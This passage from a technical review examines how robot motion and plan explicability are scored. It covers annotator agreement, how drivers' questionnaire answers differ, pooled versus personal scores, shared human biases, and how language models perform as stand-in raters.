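The model did at least as well when it had trained on the other kind of room. Jain and colleagues suggest that living rooms were easier to learn from because they had fewer activities at once. This could explain the lower error rate in bedrooms, but the error rate in living rooms also fell slightly after training on bedrooms. Both differences could be chance, given standard errors of three to five percentage points, so it is safer to conclude that changing the kind of room did no visible harm, probably because "between a person and the television" means the same in both.

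The hand-written rules did almost as well as the learned model, and in bedrooms they did slightly better than the version trained on bedrooms. For ordinary rooms with six known activities, Kulkarni and colleagues may therefore be partly right that common sense captures much of what people expect of a robot's motion. But the common sense in these rules is about not disturbing people and has little to do with moving in straight lines.

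### Work since 2025

Recent research on robot motion still uses both formulas and human ratings, but often for properties other than expectedness. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) measures legibility with a hand-written formula that assumes people expect the shortest path.

Other researchers use diffusion models, which generate a movement by gradually refining random noise. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025), one number sets the style of the movement, from −1 for ambiguous through 0 for predictable to 1 for legible. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) also covers predictable and legible styles. Such a setting makes it easy to request predictable motion, but its usefulness depends on how well the method defines "predictable".

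Work on robots that move among people relies more on human ratings. *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?* (2026) describes a dataset called SEAN Together, in which people followed a robot guide through a virtual warehouse and rated its performance. Researchers have used these ratings to predict a robot's perceived competence from its path. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (2026) predicts how competent a robot seems and how people perceive its intention. It also generates alternative behaviours, which improved the perceived competence of poor navigation by 83%.

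These ratings could help with explicability, since a guide that wanders off course probably seems both incompetent and unpredictable. But a robot that takes an unfamiliar shortcut and arrives early may seem very competent to someone who did not expect that route.

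## How far do scores learned from some people fit others?

A learned score predicts one observer's judgment from labels that other people supplied. Even a model that fits its training labels perfectly can make wrong predictions for a new observer who judges the same plans differently.

| Study | Source of the training labels | Labels per plan | People who judged the test plans |
|---|---|---|---|
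| Rover | a rule | 1 | none |
| Household robot | a rule | 1, or 2 if the label changed | 40 online recruits |
| Block stacking | labelled by hand, apparently by the researchers | apparently 1 | 13 people recruited on campus |
| Car | 20 licensed drivers | 4 | 10 people |
| Delivery robot | an unstated number of people | 2 | 9 people |
| Driving on sleet | 14 online recruits, who compared clips | none | 11 new recruits |

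Zhang and colleagues write that the 23 block-stacking plans were "manually generated and labeled", but they don't say who labelled them. If the researchers did, the study shows that their labels could guide a planner to plans that 13 other people found sensible. That result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well the model predicted any one person's labels.

None of these studies reports how well its annotators agreed with each other, or how well its model predicted the labels of a person left out of training. The Cronbach's alpha in the block-stacking study compares people's step labels with their own ratings, so it doesn't measure agreement between people. That study could have measured this agreement, since all 13 participants labelled the same 16 plans.

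The car study could also have tested its regression on a driver whose judgments were left out of training. Kulkarni and colleagues had 159 judgments, so they could have set aside one driver's eight judgments and trained on the other 151. But about 24 of those 151 would be other drivers' judgments of the same eight plans. To test on a new person and new plans together, they would have had to remove those too, leaving about 127 for training.

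Raw agreement can be misleading when most steps look normal. Two annotators who each mark 5% of steps as strange, entirely at random, will agree on about 90% of them. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The two random annotators get a kappa of 0. If two annotators each marked 20% of steps and still agreed on 90%, kappa would be 0.69.

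A benchmark for robot world models, which predict how a scene will unfold as a robot acts, gives some idea of how consistently people might label robot plans. In *RoboGaze* (2026), two annotators independently checked each of 914 clips for failures. Their agreement on whether a clip contained a failure, measured by kappa, was 0.77 for clips of up to 15 seconds and 0.63 for those over 80 seconds. They agreed less on how severe the failures were, scoring 0.61 and 0.46 respectively on a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha. People probably find it easier to agree on whether a robot has failed than on whether it did something strange, so labels of long robot plans may well be less consistent than this.

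### What 20 drivers thought a car should do

The questionnaire in the car study shows most clearly how annotators differed. The 20 drivers answered eight questions about how an autonomous car should behave.

| Question | Majority answer | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stay in the centre of the lane unless changing lanes? | yes, 16 | 4 |
| 2. Signal before changing lanes? | yes, 20 | 0 |
| 3. Signal when starting to swerve from the centre of the lane? | no, 11 | 9 |
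| 4. Signal when turning at a four-way stop? | yes, 18 | 2 |
| 5. Slow down when swerving off the centre? | yes, 15 | 5 |
| 6. Slow down for an obstacle ahead in the lane? | yes, 17 | 3 |
| 7. Move over for a parked emergency vehicle automatically, or whenever possible? | whenever possible, 11 | 9 |
| 8. At a four-way stop, wait until the intersection is clear, or only for one's turn? | until it is clear, 15 | 5 |

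A researcher wrote the majority answers into the human's model as preconditions, effects and costs. For example, 16 drivers wanted the car to stay in the centre, so in the model the car could not accelerate or slow down while moving sideways. Kulkarni and colleagues left out questions 3 and 7 because opinions on them were divided.

Leaving a question out of the model still favours one answer to it. If the model has no rule about signalling during a swerve, a car that doesn't signal counts as normal, which is what the 11 drivers thought. The other nine may still rate the car lower, for a reason the plan distances will not capture.

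The paper also contradicts itself on question 8. The table shows that 15 drivers chose to wait until the intersection is clear, but the text says that the answers favoured the other option, which the researcher wrote into the model. The paper also gives a car that waits when it is its turn to cross as an example of odd behaviour, so the two counts in the table may be swapped. If the table is correct, the human's model contradicts the answers of three-quarters of the drivers.

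Even without this problem, the model may describe few of the drivers. The drivers gave 19 minority answers to the six questions the researchers kept. If each came from a different driver, only one driver agreed with the majority on every question. If the same few drivers gave most of them, as many as 15 drivers agreed with the majority every time. If the answers were independent of each other, the expected number of such drivers is about seven.

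### When half the annotators reject a step

Suppose a car signals as it drifts towards the edge of its lane, and 10 of 20 drivers label this sensible (1) while the other 10 label it not sensible (0). The average label is 0.5, although no driver gave it that score.

The average can still be the best forecast. If the next observer is a random driver from the same population, there is a 50% chance that she accepts the step. A forecast of 0.5 then has the lowest average squared error of any single number, 0.25, compared with 0.5 for a forecast of 0 or 1.

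A conditional random field trained on all 20 drivers' labels could give the step a task label with a probability of about 0.5. A score based only on the most probable sequence of labels does not reflect this split, because it counts the step as either fully explicable or fully inexplicable.

An average of 0.5 could also mean that every driver is unsure and would accept the step about half the time. Whether drivers are unsure or have firm opinions makes no difference for a robot that meets each person once, but it matters a great deal for a car with one owner. If drivers have firm opinions, one label from the owner is enough to predict how she will react from then on, but if they are all unsure, her first label is almost no help in predicting the next.

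Average scores can also hide a badly confused minority. If 80% of people give one plan a score of 1 and the rest give it 0.4, while everyone gives another plan 0.85, the averages are 0.88 and 0.85. A planner would choose the first plan, although a fifth of the people would find most of its steps strange.

### One score for everyone, or several?

| Approach | What it predicts | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
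| One pooled score | the average reaction | a few labels per plan, from people like the future observers |
| A score per person | her own reaction | her labels on enough plans to show how she differs from others |
| A score per group | the average reaction in that group | a pooled data set for every group, and a way to place new people |
| A predicted distribution | how many people will react in each way | many people's labels on the same plans |

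The main studies all use a pooled score, which needs the least data. A pooled score works well when people mostly agree, as they do about signalling before a lane change, but two or four labels per plan are too few to show whether they agree. When a population is evenly split over a step, two annotators will still give it the same label half the time, and four will all agree one time in eight. The delivery study used two annotators per plan, so it had about a 50% chance of missing such a split on any single step.

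Predicting the distribution of people's judgments would preserve the differences between them, but it requires much more labelling. If people are evenly split on whether to accept a step, estimating the share who accept it takes 25 annotators for a standard error of 0.1 and 100 for 0.05. A model can reduce this number by combining similar steps, but it still needs some plans that many people have labelled. Nobody seems to have trained an explicability model to predict such a distribution.

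Gong and Zhang suggest the personal approach for machines with one main user, such as a car that learns from its owner's feedback while still meeting fixed requirements for safety and comfort. The difficulty is that few owners will label dozens of plans. A robot could start with the pooled score and adjust it gradually. Suppose people's average strictness varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a person's score for a single plan varies around her usual level by 0.2. After she has scored $n$ plans, the best correction is the average difference between her scores and the pooled ones, multiplied by

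$$\frac{n}{n + 0.2^2/0.1^2} = \frac{n}{n+4}$$

After four plans, the robot should apply half of the difference, and after 16 plans, 80% of it. This corrects only for how strict she is overall. Learning which steps bother her would take more labels, or a way to extend each label to similar cases.

*Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback* (2024) tries the second option for what a user wants a robot to do. Its model links her feedback to a part of the task and to a more general concept that could apply to other tasks. It identified the reason behind a preference in 74% of cases, compared with 53% for GPT-4 and 41% for a system of fixed rules. But a user's preferences may differ from what she expects, since she can get used to robot behaviour she dislikes.

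Learning scores for groups of people is a compromise between learning one set for everyone and a separate set for each person. Kulkarni and colleagues mention experts and non-experts as observers who may think about a robot's task at different levels of detail. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) describes work on explanations from other kinds of AI systems in which researchers found types of user by clustering instead of choosing the groups in advance. Collecting as many judgments for each of three groups as the car study collected in total would take about 480 judgments instead of 160. Each new user would also need to answer a few questions to be placed in a group. The driving questionnaire might work for this if drivers who disagreed with the majority on one question also tended to disagree on others.

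### A mistake that nearly everyone shares

Disagreement is only one reason why labels can mislead a robot. In the sleet study, nearly all the trainers made the same mistake.

Gong and Zhang showed participants how the car braked in ordinary conditions. They then said that the day was sleety, showed several clips in which braking varied in effectiveness, and asked which clip matched the participants' expectations. Twelve of the 14 chose one in which the car slowed down effectively, although in the simulation the road was slippery and braking worked poorly.

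Gong and Zhang attribute this to availability bias, the tendency to overestimate how likely things are when they come easily to mind. People usually drive in good conditions, so they expect the brakes to work. But the participants had just watched the brakes work well, which may have influenced their choice. Testing a group that had not seen the first clip would have shown how much of the effect came from everyday experience. With only 14 participants, the share in the wider population could be anywhere from about 60% to 96%.

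More annotators would not correct this belief. If $b$ is the error that people share and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their individual differences, the average of $n$ independent answers has an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Suppose braking works 30% of the time on sleet, but people's estimates average 80%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Averaging 100 annotators' estimates instead of four reduces the random error from 10 points to 2, but the shared error stays at 50 points.

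Whether this is a problem depends on what the robot uses the answers for. An explicability score is supposed to reflect what people expect, even if they are wrong, so the mistaken belief that brakes work on sleet is correct data, and more annotators make the score more accurate. The danger comes when a robot uses the same labels to decide how to drive. The robot needs its own information about the road, and a designer can limit how much risk it may take to look normal. Telling passengers that the road is slippery might also change what they expect.

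Scores learned from annotators can be systematically wrong for the people who will watch the robot if the two groups differ. Licensed drivers may judge a car differently from passengers who have never driven, and students may not react like warehouse workers. Recruiting another hundred students would only measure students' opinions more precisely, so researchers need annotators from the population that will meet the robot.

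### Do labels depend on what people have already seen?

Gong and Zhang assume that people's mistaken beliefs do not change easily as they watch the robot. They consider this reasonable for ingrained biases, but acknowledge that someone who merely lacks information may soon learn. A person's labels could then change during a single session.

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how a robot's record affects the feedback people give it. Each of 60 participants supervised a robot arm as it tried to put 64 coloured shapes into matching holes, and could push the arm towards the right hole at any time. The arm headed for the right hole in 75% of trials for half the participants and in 25% for the other half.

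The researchers expected people to trust the better robot and miss more of its mistakes. The opposite happened.

| | Robot right in 25% of trials | Robot right in 75% of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes that people failed to correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Correct movements that people interrupted | 2.0% | 9.8% |

People also stepped in earlier with the better robot. When it moved along short, efficient paths, they stepped in with 14% of its path remaining on average, compared with 5% for the worse robot. Wang, Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. Fatigue might also explain some of the missed corrections, because the worse robot needed pushing in three-quarters of the trials.

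If each correction counts as a label for a wrong movement, the rates in the table imply that the two groups gave similar numbers of incorrect labels, roughly six per person for the worse robot and five for the better one. But nearly all the errors for the worse robot were mistakes that people didn't correct, while nearly all the errors for the better robot were needless corrections. A model trained on the labels for the worse robot would be too lenient for the group that saw the better one.

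People also missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second. The study had only ten people for each combination of success rate and movement style, and judging whether a robot chose the wrong hole differs from judging whether its plan is strange. Still, people who knew exactly what the robot should do judged it differently depending on its record. Judgments of strangeness could shift even more, because they have no correct answer to check against.

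What people believe about a robot's learning can also affect their feedback. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some, the robot's gaze or responsiveness made it seem to learn when it did not, and people still changed the timing of their demonstrations and exaggerated their movements to help it. The review is preliminary and covers teaching rather than labeling robot behavior as strange, but an annotator who thinks a robot is learning from her might forgive early oddities and become stricter later.

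In the block-stacking study, each person labelled 16 plans, and most drivers in the car study scored eight plans. Neither paper reports whether people's labels changed as they saw more plans. Researchers could test this by showing each person the plans in a different random order and comparing the labels a plan gets when shown first and when shown last. A large difference would mean a robot needs one score for new observers and another for people who have worked with it for a month.

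### Can a language model stand in for the annotators?

All these remedies need more labels, and people's time is expensive. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* notes that surveys interrupt people's interaction with a robot, and that even the field's large data sets are small for machine learning. A language model could label thousands of plans cheaply.

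Verma and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 as stand-ins for human observers. A robot would query the model about whether an observer would find its plan explicable, then revise the plan if the answer was no. The overall distribution of GPT-4's answers differed from people's by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and from the researchers' intended answers by 0.3. A stand-in should be closer to people than to the intended answers. However, this comparison ignores which answer belongs to which plan, so a model could pass by saying "yes" as often as people do, but about different plans.

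They also asked GPT-4 the same questions ten times with its randomness set to the maximum, and its answers switched between "yes" and "no". The proportion of each answer depends on the randomness setting, and nothing makes it match the share of people who would give that answer.

Wachowiak and colleagues instead took GPT-4's single most likely answer to each question. They acknowledge that this reinforces the habit of looking only at averages, even though people's answers vary. They suggest using the model's probabilities for each possible rating, or asking it to answer as people of different backgrounds. Either method could produce a predicted distribution, but researchers would have to check it against real people's answers. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step lowered the average correlation with people's ratings of surprise, intention and desirability by 0.12.

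These results are now mostly of historical interest. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Lockwood and colleagues tested five models, including a newer one, Claude Sonnet 4.5. When it rated the same conversation five times, its ratings were almost identical, so its errors about strangeness were not random. Seven people had found their conversation both enjoyable and strange, and all five models rated all seven as comfortable. Averaging the models' answers would therefore not remove this mistake, just as more trainers would not have corrected the belief about brakes. The models' ratings also varied less than people's, with a standard deviation of 0.72 compared with 1.12.

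Models from 2026 do well on more clear-cut judgments. In *R^3* (2026), a study of robots that reason in words, three people and three models graded 100 written answers. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the majority of the people on 93 answers, Gemini 3.6 Flash on 91, and Qwen3.5, a smaller open model, on 90. Individual annotators matched the majority on an average of 94.7 answers, but this average is raised by counting each annotator's own grade in the majority. If three people answered yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, each would match the majority 75% of the time, while someone outside the group would match it 50% of the time. The models may therefore have been as good as another human annotator, or better.

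*R2S-Eval* (2026) uses a vision-language model to compare pairs of videos of robots attempting the same task. The model must pick the video in each pair where the robot performed better, and a formula like the logistic choice model turns these choices into a ranking. Gong and Zhang collected judgments from people in a very similar way, but those judgments were about how expected the robot's behaviour was.

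No published study seems to have compared a current language model's labels for the steps of a robot's plan with people's labels. The labels that 13 people gave the block-stacking plans would be a fair standard for such a test. Researchers could predict each person's labels from those of the other 12, then see whether a language model predicts them as accurately.
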